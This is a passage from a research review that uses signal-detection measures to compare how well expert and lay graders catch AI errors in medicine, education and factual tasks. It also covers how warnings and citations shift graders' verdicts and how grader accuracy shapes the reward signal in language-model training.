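Experts can also assess an AI system's grading. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated their agreement with each score on a five-point scale. Dong and colleagues had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

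The analysis compared 26 planted errors with 80 AI scores that were within one point of the reference score. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, the teachers rejected 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct scores. These rates give a d′ of 1.13 and a c of +0.72. The AUC, which uses all five levels of agreement, was 0.77. Bell curves of equal width with that AUC would have a d′ of 1.05, close to the 1.13 calculated from the rejection rates.

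The teachers were therefore lenient, but partly because the researchers counted the middle rating as acceptance, when a teacher who chose it may have been undecided. Leniency also suited the task, because only about a quarter of the scores in the analysis were wrong. For someone with a d′ of 1.13 who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, the formula for the best threshold gives a c of about +1.0, which is even more lenient than the teachers were.

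Teachers caught larger errors much more often, detecting 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. With the same false rejection rate throughout, d′ rises from 0.7 to 1.1 to 1.4. They also caught too much praise more often than too much criticism (51% compared with 40%). A single d′ for "expert graders" would therefore depend heavily on which errors the researchers planted.

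One researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which could have biased them towards the AI. This seems to have made little difference to catching errors, since the AUC stayed at 0.77 or 0.78 when Dong and colleagues used four summaries of the teachers' earlier scores instead.

The teachers' area of expertise matters more. They knew about teaching but not always about the subject of the video. In a video about meiosis, a form of cell division, the narrator placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 teachers accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI judge flagged the error.

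Dong and colleagues left out planted errors that people couldn't verify from the video alone, so the test excluded the errors on which subject knowledge would help most. They also had no lay group for this test, so the d′ of 1.13 may be the result of teaching experience or just what any careful person would achieve.

### Physicians with different training judging the same advice

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Everyone saw the same eight chest X-rays, each with a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was right for six randomly chosen cases and wrong for the other two. Participants rated the quality of the advice and then made their own diagnosis.

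The headline results don't include the two error rates, but we can calculate them. With wrong advice on two cases, 28.3% of the radiologists diagnosed both correctly and 27.5% diagnosed neither correctly, so the rest got one right, for an average of 50% correct. They did 40 percentage points better with right advice, or about 90%. The same calculation for the other physicians gives 38% correct with wrong advice and 75% with right advice. In the table, a correct diagnosis after wrong advice counts as a caught error, and an incorrect diagnosis after right advice counts as a false rejection.

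| Group | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | +0.6 |
| Other physicians | 38% | 25% | 0.4 | +0.5 |

The radiologists rejected more of the wrong advice and less of the right advice, which a difference in threshold alone can't produce. Both groups were about equally lenient. The radiologists made fewer mistakes with either kind of advice, although, as Gaube and colleagues emphasise, wrong advice harmed both groups by similar amounts (40 and 38 points).

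These diagnoses reflect skill in reading X-rays as well as in judging advice, and no group worked without advice. The quality ratings separate the two skills better. Both groups rated right advice highly, but radiologists rated wrong advice 1.00 point lower, and the other physicians rated it 0.40 lower. Radiologists might have used more of the rating scale, which would exaggerate the difference, but the diagnoses also suggest that they tell right advice from wrong better.

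The experiment also shows a clear change in threshold. Human experts had written all the advice, but Gaube and colleagues told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it was labelled as AI, and the drop was similar for right and wrong advice. The other physicians showed no reliable difference. The label made no significant difference to the radiologists' diagnoses.

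Experience within a single profession may have a similar effect on how well people tell right AI answers from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw suggestions that the researchers attributed to a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

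| Readers | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion | d′, at least | c, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 79.7% | 0.0 | +0.84 |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 81.3% | 0.2 | +0.79 |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 82.3% | 0.8 | +0.52 |

The very experienced radiologists caught more of the AI's errors than the others did, and they also accepted slightly more of its right suggestions. Distrust alone would have led them to reject more of the right suggestions. They therefore caught the extra errors because they were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones and somewhat stricter about accepting suggestions.

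The d′ values are minimums because the scale has several categories. A reader could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category, and the table counts that as accepting the suggestion. If inexperienced readers did this more often, the true gap between the groups is smaller than these values suggest. Each group also had only about nine readers on average. As Sánchez points out, wrong suggestions were far more common than they would be from a system in clinical use.

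The result seems to conflict with the large American study of mammograms, in which years of experience had no significant link to accuracy. But those radiologists read the images without seeing a suggested answer. Perhaps experience helps radiologists keep their first impression when a machine gives a different answer, and does less to improve that impression.

### Laypeople and physicians with AI advice on skin conditions

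*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments behind the claim that expertise protects people from wrong AI advice. *Nature Medicine* published them in August 2026 under a different title. In the first experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged each photograph with and without the verdict of an AI system, which was right about ten of them and wrong about two. Some people saw only the verdict and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images or a plain-language explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

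Laypeople were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with AI. Written explanations had the largest effects, raising accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowering it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. The verdict without an explanation raised accuracy by 8.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong.

With only two possible answers, anyone who disagrees with the AI's verdict is right exactly when the AI is wrong. These accuracy figures can therefore be converted into a catch rate and a false rejection rate. The table is based on the assumption that each group of laypeople was right 69.7% of the time without help, whether or not the AI got the photograph right. The first row compares their unaided answers with AI verdicts they hadn't seen.

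| Laypeople's information | Wrong AI verdicts rejected | Right AI verdicts rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 70% | 30% | 1.03 | 0.00 |
| AI verdict and confidence | 55% | 22% | 0.91 | +0.33 |
| AI verdict and written explanation | 49% | 17% | 0.92 | +0.50 |

Seeing the AI's verdict made laypeople more lenient towards the AI, and a written explanation made them more lenient still. Their ability to tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones hardly changed. If laypeople were right about only half of the photographs that misled the AI, because those photographs were harder for people too, every d′ would fall to about 0.6, but the pattern would be the same. A shift in threshold would produce almost exactly the effect that Xu and colleagues call a double-edged sword.

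In Zewe's MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that a wrong model harms performance more than a right one helps it. This is partly because laypeople could gain at most about 30 points from right advice but lose about 70 from wrong advice. With written explanations, they made 44% of the possible gain and suffered 30% of the possible loss, so they weren't following the AI blindly.

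The second experiment involved 153 primary care physicians, whose accuracy changed by no more than about two points when the AI was wrong. Zewe reports that clinicians were more likely to recognise the AI's mistakes. But the physicians had a much harder task, because they had to name the skin condition in each photograph, with up to three guesses, instead of choosing between two answers. Without AI, their first guess was right only 11.5% of the time on the study's four main conditions, so following every wrong suggestion could have lowered their accuracy by only about 11.5 points, compared with 70 for the laypeople.

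Many of the wrong suggestions that physicians may have accepted also don't show up in accuracy scores. If a physician wrongly thinks that a rash is eczema and then adopts the AI's wrong suggestion of psoriasis, the score doesn't change, because both diagnoses are wrong. To measure the catch rate, the researchers would have to count how often the final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one.

The physicians also rejected many correct AI suggestions as their first choice. On the four main conditions, the AI was right in 80% of cases, but physicians using it were right on their first guess in only about 33%. Even if all their correct first guesses came from cases where the AI was right, they put its correct diagnosis first in at most about 41% of those cases. They included the right diagnosis among their three guesses about 60% of the time, up from 16% without AI. So they seem to have taken the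 AI's suggestions seriously but often kept their own idea in first place, as someone with a strict threshold for accepting advice would.

### Medical students on the physicians' task

Xu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. We would expect this if the physicians had a stricter threshold for accepting advice. The physicians might also be better at telling right advice from wrong, but we can't infer that from their greater resistance to wrong advice, because they resisted right advice more too.

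The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, who gave correct diagnoses only when the AI was right. After statistical adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 13.0. It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

This measure has a serious weakness on such a hard task. Each physician saw two or three photographs that the AI misdiagnosed. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get all of those photographs wrong about three times in four. The measure would then count that person as deferential, provided that their correct answers all came on photographs the AI got right. Physicians may score lower just because they can diagnose more conditions unaided. That ability is useful in a grader,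 but it isn't evidence that they examine the AI's suggestions more critically.

The link between deference and years of practice is also uneven. In the adjusted results, participants with 10 to 20 years of medical experience were 16 points less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years. For those with more than 20 years, the difference was only 3 points and could easily be chance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, nevertheless describes the physicians' resilience as scaling directly with clinical experience.

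### Right answers that physicians don't use

A grader who resists wrong advice is more useful if they can also recognise an answer better than their own. Sánchez describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 and their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

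The physicians would therefore have done much better if they had adopted GPT-4's answers. Perhaps they rejected good suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or asked poor questions and never saw the good suggestions. The trial didn't measure which of these happened. If the first explanation is right, they had a high false rejection rate on answers from a model that outperformed them.

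AI's mistakes can also mislead physicians trained to use it. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, changed how readily they rejected answers, or did nothing.

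Experts may also be more likely to miss a problem when an AI fails to flag it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers may have become less able to see these cancers, or they may have demanded stronger evidence before overruling the AI. To tell which, we'd need to know how often they raised false alarms on healthy women whom the AI had also left unflagged. Someone who grades a medical answer faces a similar risk when the answer omits a warning, because nothing in the answer looks wrong.

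When people see the AI's answer may also matter. In the skin experiments, some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's first. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. Participants were assigned at random, so differences in knowledge between the groups are a less likely explanation here than in the comparison with students. But the 153 physicians were split among eight versions of the experiment, with only about 19 in each, so a difference of this size could still be due to chance.

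If the effect is real, it applies to most grading, because graders normally read the AI's answer before forming their own. A developer could test for the effect by asking half of its experts to write a brief answer first, then comparing how many wrong and how many right AI answers each half rejects.

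## Whether warnings, labels and citations move the threshold or the discrimination

Alongside an answer, graders often see a notice that AI can make mistakes, a label naming the author or a list of sources, and each can change their verdict. In experiments, general warnings and author labels usually have small effects, and often change only how readily people reject answers. Citations have larger effects. Physicians accepted far more answers, both right and wrong, when the citations looked supportive, but people who opened real sources seemed better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

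### How a cue changes the two measures

Suppose a cue makes the average right answer look worse by an amount a and the average wrong answer look worse by an amount b, both in standard deviations. The peaks of the two humps then lie at a and d′ + b instead of 0 and d′. If the grader still rejects everything beyond the same point,

new d′ = d′ + b − a

new c = c − (a + b)/2.

A cue that makes all answers look equally worse (a = b) lowers c but doesn't change d′. The verdicts are the same as if the grader had moved the line, so both count as a threshold shift here. A cue changes discrimination only if it affects right and wrong answers differently. The table applies some invented cues to the layperson from the opening example.

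| What the layperson sees | a | b | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0 | 0 | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | +0.42 |
| A warning that casts doubt on everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 69% | 37% | 0.84 | −0.08 |
| A warning that prompts useful checking | 0 | 0.5 | 69% | 20% | 1.34 | +0.17 |
| A persuasive citation | −0.2 | −0.6 | 27% | 15% | 0.44 | +0.82 |

The two warnings produce the same catch rate, so only the false rejection rate shows which one helped. The citation changes both discrimination and the measured threshold, c, because it makes wrong answers look better by more than it does right ones. A warning that prompts useful checking also lowers c, even though the layperson rejects no more right answers than before. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the peaks for right and wrong answers, and that midpoint has moved.

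### Citations that seem to support the answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested citations on 46 physicians working in dermatology. They built CORA, a system that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, then has a language model answer from the passages it finds. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in all. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, marked whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

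Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Chanda and colleagues then looked at the cases where only the physician or only CORA had been right at first. When CORA was right, physicians adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they judged at least one citation supportive, and 34.0% of the time if they didn't. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own right answer 34.8% of the time if they judged at least one citation supportive, and 92.0% of the time if they didn't.

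Keeping a right answer against wrong advice counts as a caught error, and failing to adopt right advice counts as a false rejection. The table gives approximate 95% intervals, which don't account for each physician having made several decisions.

| Physician's view of the citations | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None supportive | 23 of 25 (92%) | 33 of 50 (66%) | 0.99 (0.19 to 1.79) | −0.91 (−1.31 to −0.51) |
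| At least one supportive | 8 of 23 (35%) | 28 of 121 (23%) | 0.35 (−0.24 to 0.93) | +0.56 (0.27 to 0.85) |
| All cases | 31 of 48 (65%) | 61 of 171 (36%) | 0.74 | 0.00 |

The difference in threshold is large, about 1.5, and very unlikely to be due to chance. The drop in d′ of 0.65 is much less certain, with an interval from a drop of 1.6 to a rise of 0.3. So the fall in resistance to wrong advice, from 92% to 35%, mostly reflects a greater readiness to accept any advice.

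The citations may not have caused all of this. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive citations at random, and physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources generously. The support rating would then partly reflect the physician's opinion of the answer, and grouping decisions by that rating would produce a gap in acceptance even if the citations had no effect. As Chanda and colleagues say, a proper test would vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

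The two rates also come from different questions. Physicians could reject wrong advice only on questions they had first answered correctly, and could reject correct advice only on questions they had first answered wrongly. They presumably knew more about the first group, so d′ here partly measures their own knowledge of dermatology. The catch rates are based on only 25 and 23 decisions.

Physicians also had some reason to accept answers more readily when the citations seemed to support them. They found no support for 25 of the 48 wrong answers, compared with 50 of the 171 right ones. Rejecting every answer without apparent support and accepting the rest would have given a d′ of 0.60. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements with apparent support. It was still right in 50 of the 75 without it, but physicians rejected two thirds of those 50 right answers. If they had sided with CORA in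 all 219 disagreements, they would have been right 78% of the time instead of 64%. Their strict threshold when they saw no support prevented some serious errors but lowered their overall accuracy.

### Showing sources and opening them

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report a randomised experiment on laypeople that separates the effects of citations from those of explanations. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The last two columns are calculated from how often people's answers differed from Theta's.

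| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | +0.61 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | +0.86 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | +0.15 | +0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | +0.10 | +0.79 |

The negative values of d′ come from the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to look better than its right ones.

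An explanation raised c by about 0.25, with or without sources, and had no consistent effect on d′. Sources hardly changed c, but they raised d′ by 0.48 when there was no explanation and by 0.27 when there was one. Written explanations also made laypeople more lenient in the skin-photograph experiments by Xu and colleagues.

People clicked a source only about a quarter of the time. When they did, they rejected 37.0% of the wrong answers and 18.3% of the right ones, for a d′ of 0.57. When they saw sources but didn't click, the rates were 24.2% and 25.2%, and d′ was almost zero. The values of c were nearly the same, at +0.62 and +0.68. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from reading the sources, though people who choose to click may be more careful in other ways.

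Every source in the experiment was real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could often find the correct answer there. Physicians had a harder task with CORA's passages, because a passage could discuss the right disease without answering the question. A grader who checks only that the source is on the right topic will wrongly treat many incorrect answers as supported.

### An instruction to distrust the AI

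A warning tells people to be careful but, unlike a citation, gives them nothing to check. In Peters and Scharlau (2025), *Interacting with fallible AI*, a warning made almost no difference. The 131 participants classified images in four small experiments, two in a laboratory and two online. Some sorted coloured shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples, while others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Everyone classified 216 images alone, then 216 on another day with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then its accuracy fell in steps to 45% before returning to 90%.

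Peters and Scharlau told half of the participants that the AI was very good, might make some errors and was worth using. The other half were told the same, but also that some errors could be obvious to humans and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest. This second group was also told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The researchers fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model of the kind described earlier. Their published d′ estimates measure how well people classified the images, not how well they judged the advice. AI help raised d′ by 0.85 in the distrust group and by 0.89 in the other. Correct advice helped the distrust group a little less (a gain of 1.4 compared with 1.5), and the interval for that difference excluded zero. Wrong advice hurt both groups about equally.

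The numbers of accepted and rejected pieces of advice give the measures that matter for grading.

| Instruction | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 54.0% | 14.1% | 1.17 | +0.49 |
| Distrust | 55.8% | 14.9% | 1.19 | +0.45 |

The distrustful participants rejected slightly more of both the right and the wrong advice, and they told the two apart practically as well as the neutral group did. Because about 80% of the advice was right, even a tiny rise in the rate of false rejections outweighed the extra errors caught. For every 100 pieces of advice, the distrustful group caught about 0.4 more errors but rejected about 0.6 more right answers. Their accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 79.4% for the neutral group, a difference too small to show that distrust does harm.

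This was a mild test of warnings, since participants read the instruction only once and the neutral group also knew that the AI made errors. But participants who said they distrusted the AI more showed a similar pattern. They tended to lose less from wrong advice and gain less from right advice, as we would expect from a stricter threshold.

### Naming the author

*Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text* (Flores Cruz, 2026), a University of Central Florida dissertation, tested whether readers become more suspicious when they know that an AI wrote a text. Participants looked for inconsistencies in AI-generated passages. Some believed that a human had written the passages, some that an AI had, and some saw no author. The label had no significant effect on the catch rate, discrimination or threshold, but participants with better reading comprehension and working memory found more errors.

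Labels may matter more to people with a professional opinion of AI, such as the radiologists who rated chest X-ray advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI.

In a second experiment, Flores Cruz varied how fast the words appeared. People shown 100 words per minute caught more inconsistencies than people shown 600, and Flores Cruz concludes in the dissertation that slower presentation improved detection. But the people in the slower condition were also more willing to report an inconsistency, and their discrimination wasn't significantly better. They may therefore have caught more because they had a lower threshold.

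Telling judges how common errors are can move their threshold much further than an author's name does. Telling police officers that half of the confessions were false had this effect, and AI judges respond in a similar way. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked language models whether texts were AI-generated, and raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. The models' thresholds moved towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the models gave nearly every text the same verdict whatever the stated share. Across all 72, the threshold (c) changed by 1.19 on average, and discrimination (d′) changed by only 0.14, in no consistent direction.

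### Warnings that prompt closer checking

A warning could still be useful. A reader who takes it seriously might reread the answer, compare it with what they know and notice a mistake they would otherwise have missed. Right answers would pass this check, so the catch rate would rise without an increase in the false rejection rate.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They showed 419 people 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. A third of the answers were right, a third contained small fabrications and a third contained large ones. In an answer about Napoleon's height, the small fabrication was 5 feet 4 inches instead of 5 feet 6.5, and the large one was 7 feet 2. About half of the participants saw a warning with every answer that it "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

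Participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The table counts a rating of 1 or 2 as a rejection.

| | Right answers rejected | Small errors caught | Large errors caught | d′, small errors | d′, large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 8.6% | 25.3% | 48.4% | 0.70 | 1.32 |
| Warning | 8.0% | 31.8% | 57.4% | 0.93 | 1.59 |

The warning raised d′ by about a quarter of a point for both kinds of error. If "unsure" also counts as a rejection, the gains shrink to 0.10 and 0.13. The warning also lowered the average accuracy rating of the wrong answers but not of the right ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This is good evidence that a warning can improve discrimination, at least for errors that a reader can spot by thinking harder. As Nahar and colleagues note, a warning can motivate people to look for errors, but they also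 need enough ability or knowledge to find them.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got results that depended on the task. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated two quantities, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. For some, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, the reminder went with better discrimination, a d′ of 0.70 compared with 0.26 for unaltered advice. With so few decisions, though, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.1 to 1.0. On the estimates, d′ was 0.57 with the reminder and 0.56 without it, while c fell from +0.56 to +0.36. (These figures count a participant as accepting the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it.)

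Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed this kind of research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used the system's diagnostic advice. Another warning reduced people's trust in AI as a source but not the influence of specific false claims. Some readers may even become more lenient. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that they may take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and that readers soon stop noticing a warning attached to every answer.

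Blanchard and colleagues consider more specific warnings more promising. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people find its errors in three tasks. A reader warned that a model often miscalculates children's drug doses, for example, knows which answers to check. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so any gain in discrimination has to come from the reader's own checking.

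A chatbot's tone may also affect how people judge its answers. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2025) gave students a hard quiz with help from either a polite or a neutral chatbot. Students with the polite chatbot were modestly better at detecting its false answers, and also more sceptical. But the researchers had used AI to rewrite the neutral answers politely, which may have changed more than the tone. One polite false answer ended by saying that an architect's role "warrants polite further inquiry", which a careful reader could take as a hint that the answer was doubtful.

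### Warnings that look like expertise

A warning that only the experts see can raise their catch rate without improving their discrimination, as can an invitation that leads them to expect errors. The warning can also come before the study. For example, a hospital may have told its physicians for months not to trust chatbots, and they would bring that suspicion to the task.

The catch rate was badly misleading on the logic questions in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. Besides the reminder, the researchers tested red highlighting on the model's low-confidence words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it.

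| Form of advice | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | +0.28 |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Answer only implied | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.07 |

The reminder is the least effective of the three changes by catch rate but the most effective by d′, because the other two also led people to reject correct advice more often.

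Citations can create the opposite error by hiding real skill. If experts grade answers with sources attached and laypeople grade the same answers without them, persuasive citations could lower the experts' catch rate. Both groups should therefore see the same display. To measure the display's effect, researchers could randomly assign half of the experts and half of the laypeople to see the warning or the citations, and calculate d′ and c for all four groups.

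Such a study could also test whether experts benefit more from warnings. Experts who reread an answer can use their knowledge to find the mistake, while laypeople may only become more suspicious. The same warning would then raise d′ for experts and lower c for laypeople. To help show which graders had checked the answer, the study could record whether they open a source and ask them to mark the sentence that proves the answer.

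## Accept-or-reject grades as a training reward

A warning or a citation that changes graders' verdicts also changes what a model learns from them. In the simplest form of training, the model gets a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. How quickly it improves then depends mainly on Youden's J, the catch rate minus the false rejection rate.

### From verdicts to a gradient

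Let P be the chance that the model's answer is right. A right answer earns the reward unless the grader falsely rejects it, and a wrong answer earns it only if the grader misses the error. The average reward is therefore

expected reward = P × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − P) × (1 − catch rate)

= (1 − catch rate) + J × P.

The first term, 1 − catch rate, is the reward the model would get if all its answers were wrong. It stays the same whatever the model does, as long as the grader has one fixed catch rate for all wrong answers and one fixed false rejection rate for all right ones. Only the second term grows as the model gives more right answers.

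Developers usually train language models this way with a policy gradient method, which changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. That direction, together with the steepness of the rise, is the gradient. A constant has no gradient, so

gradient of expected reward = J × gradient of P.

An error-free grader has a J of 1. A grader with a J of 0.30 produces, on average, a gradient in the same direction but 30% as large. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove this for a common training method in *Noise-corrected GRPO*.

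If J is 0, the verdicts contain no information about which answers are right. A grader who rejects 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones rewards both at the same rate, so the model drifts at random. If J is negative, the grader rejects right answers more often than wrong ones, and training makes the model worse.

People can have a negative J on misleading questions. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, laypeople who saw only the AI's answer had a J of −0.11, so using their verdicts as a reward would have trained a model to repeat popular misconceptions.

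### What the threshold does to J

In the opening example, J is 0.30 for the layperson, 0.32 for the sceptic and 0.55 for the discriminating expert. The sceptic catches 50% more errors than the layperson, but false rejections cancel nearly all of the benefit, so the sceptic's training signal is only about 7% stronger. The expert catches no more errors than the sceptic, yet gives a signal more than 80% stronger than the layperson's.

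Agarwal and colleagues tested medical graduates on questions about drugs. The graduates' J was about twice the laypeople's, so their verdicts would have given about twice the signal, whatever their thresholds were.

The threshold still affects J. In the model with two bell curves of equal width,

J = Φ(d′/2 − c) − Φ(−d′/2 − c),

which is highest when c is 0. A grader who becomes slightly stricter catches a few more wrong answers and rejects a few more right ones. This raises J as long as the wrong-answer curve is higher than the right-answer curve at the cutoff, and the two curves cross at c = 0.

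Moderate shifts in threshold lower J only slightly from its peak. With the layperson's discrimination, the highest possible J is 0.33, and the layperson and the sceptic are both close to it. Extreme shifts lower J more: at c = −1, a grader with that discrimination would catch 92% of the wrong answers and reject 72% of the right ones, for a J of 0.20. The discriminating expert would have to become strict enough to reject 64% of right answers before J fell to the layperson's maximum.

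A threshold that is best for deciding which answers to use can be poor for training. Suppose only 5% of the answers are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The discriminating expert makes the fewest mistakes at a c of about +1.9, where they catch 12% of the wrong answers and reject 0.4% of the right ones. J is then 0.12, about a fifth of what it was. An expert who reasonably accepts doubtful answers from a reliable model therefore provides a weak training signal. To get the highest J, a developer should ask graders to judge as if half of the answers were wrong and both kinds of mistake were equally bad.

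### When training rescales the rewards

This advice changes if the training method rescales the rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes the constant term and leaves J unchanged, but the division makes the signal depend on how often the grader accepts answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap between the average rescaled rewards for right and wrong answers is

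J ÷ √[q(1 − q)],

where q is the share of all answers that the grader accepts. The table gives this gap for a model that is mostly wrong, half right or mostly right.

| Grader | 5% of answers right | 50% right | 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Sceptic | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Discriminating expert | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.31 |
| Error-free grader | 4.59 | 2.00 | 4.59 |

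When 5% of the answers are right, the layperson accepts 51.5% of all answers and the sceptic accepts 26.6%. The sceptic's verdicts vary less, so the method divides them by a smaller number, which widens the sceptic's gap. When 95% are right, the layperson accepts 78.5% and the sceptic 55.4%, so the layperson's verdicts vary less and the layperson has the advantage. A strict threshold therefore helps a model that is mostly wrong and hurts one that is mostly right. Better discrimination helps both models, since the expert's gap is 1.7 to 2 times as large as the layperson's or the sceptic's.

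The same ratio also measures how strong the training signal is relative to random variation, even if the developer doesn't rescale the rewards. The number of grades needed for an equally precise gradient is roughly inversely proportional to the square of this ratio, so one expert grade is worth about three layperson grades when half the answers are right, and about four when 5% are. If experts cost ten times as much, a developer could get a better signal for the same money from laypeople, as long as the laypeople's mistakes were random.

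### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. Automatic tests, rather than human graders, judged each program, and the researchers simulated grading errors by reversing some of the verdicts at random. Each row below is an average of five training runs. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training.

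| Wrong programs rejected | Right programs rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 40% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results follow the order of J, and the model got worse only when J was negative. It got worse very quickly when J was −0.1. Rad and colleagues suspect that the training software contributed, because it gave no reward to answers over the length limit, even if they were right.

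The two checkers with a J of 0.3 show the effect of strictness. For a model that is right 12.8% of the time, the formula gives a gap of 1.56 for the strict checker and 0.68 for the lenient one, and the strict checker did produce the better model. Rad and colleagues connect this result to their analysis of late training, but that analysis predicts the opposite order, with a nearly perfect model improving faster under a checker that never rejects right answers. The models in the experiment still failed about five problems in six, so the calculation for a mostly wrong model is more relevant.

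Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, random errors in the rewards should change how fast a model learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches. Their runs stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to test this.

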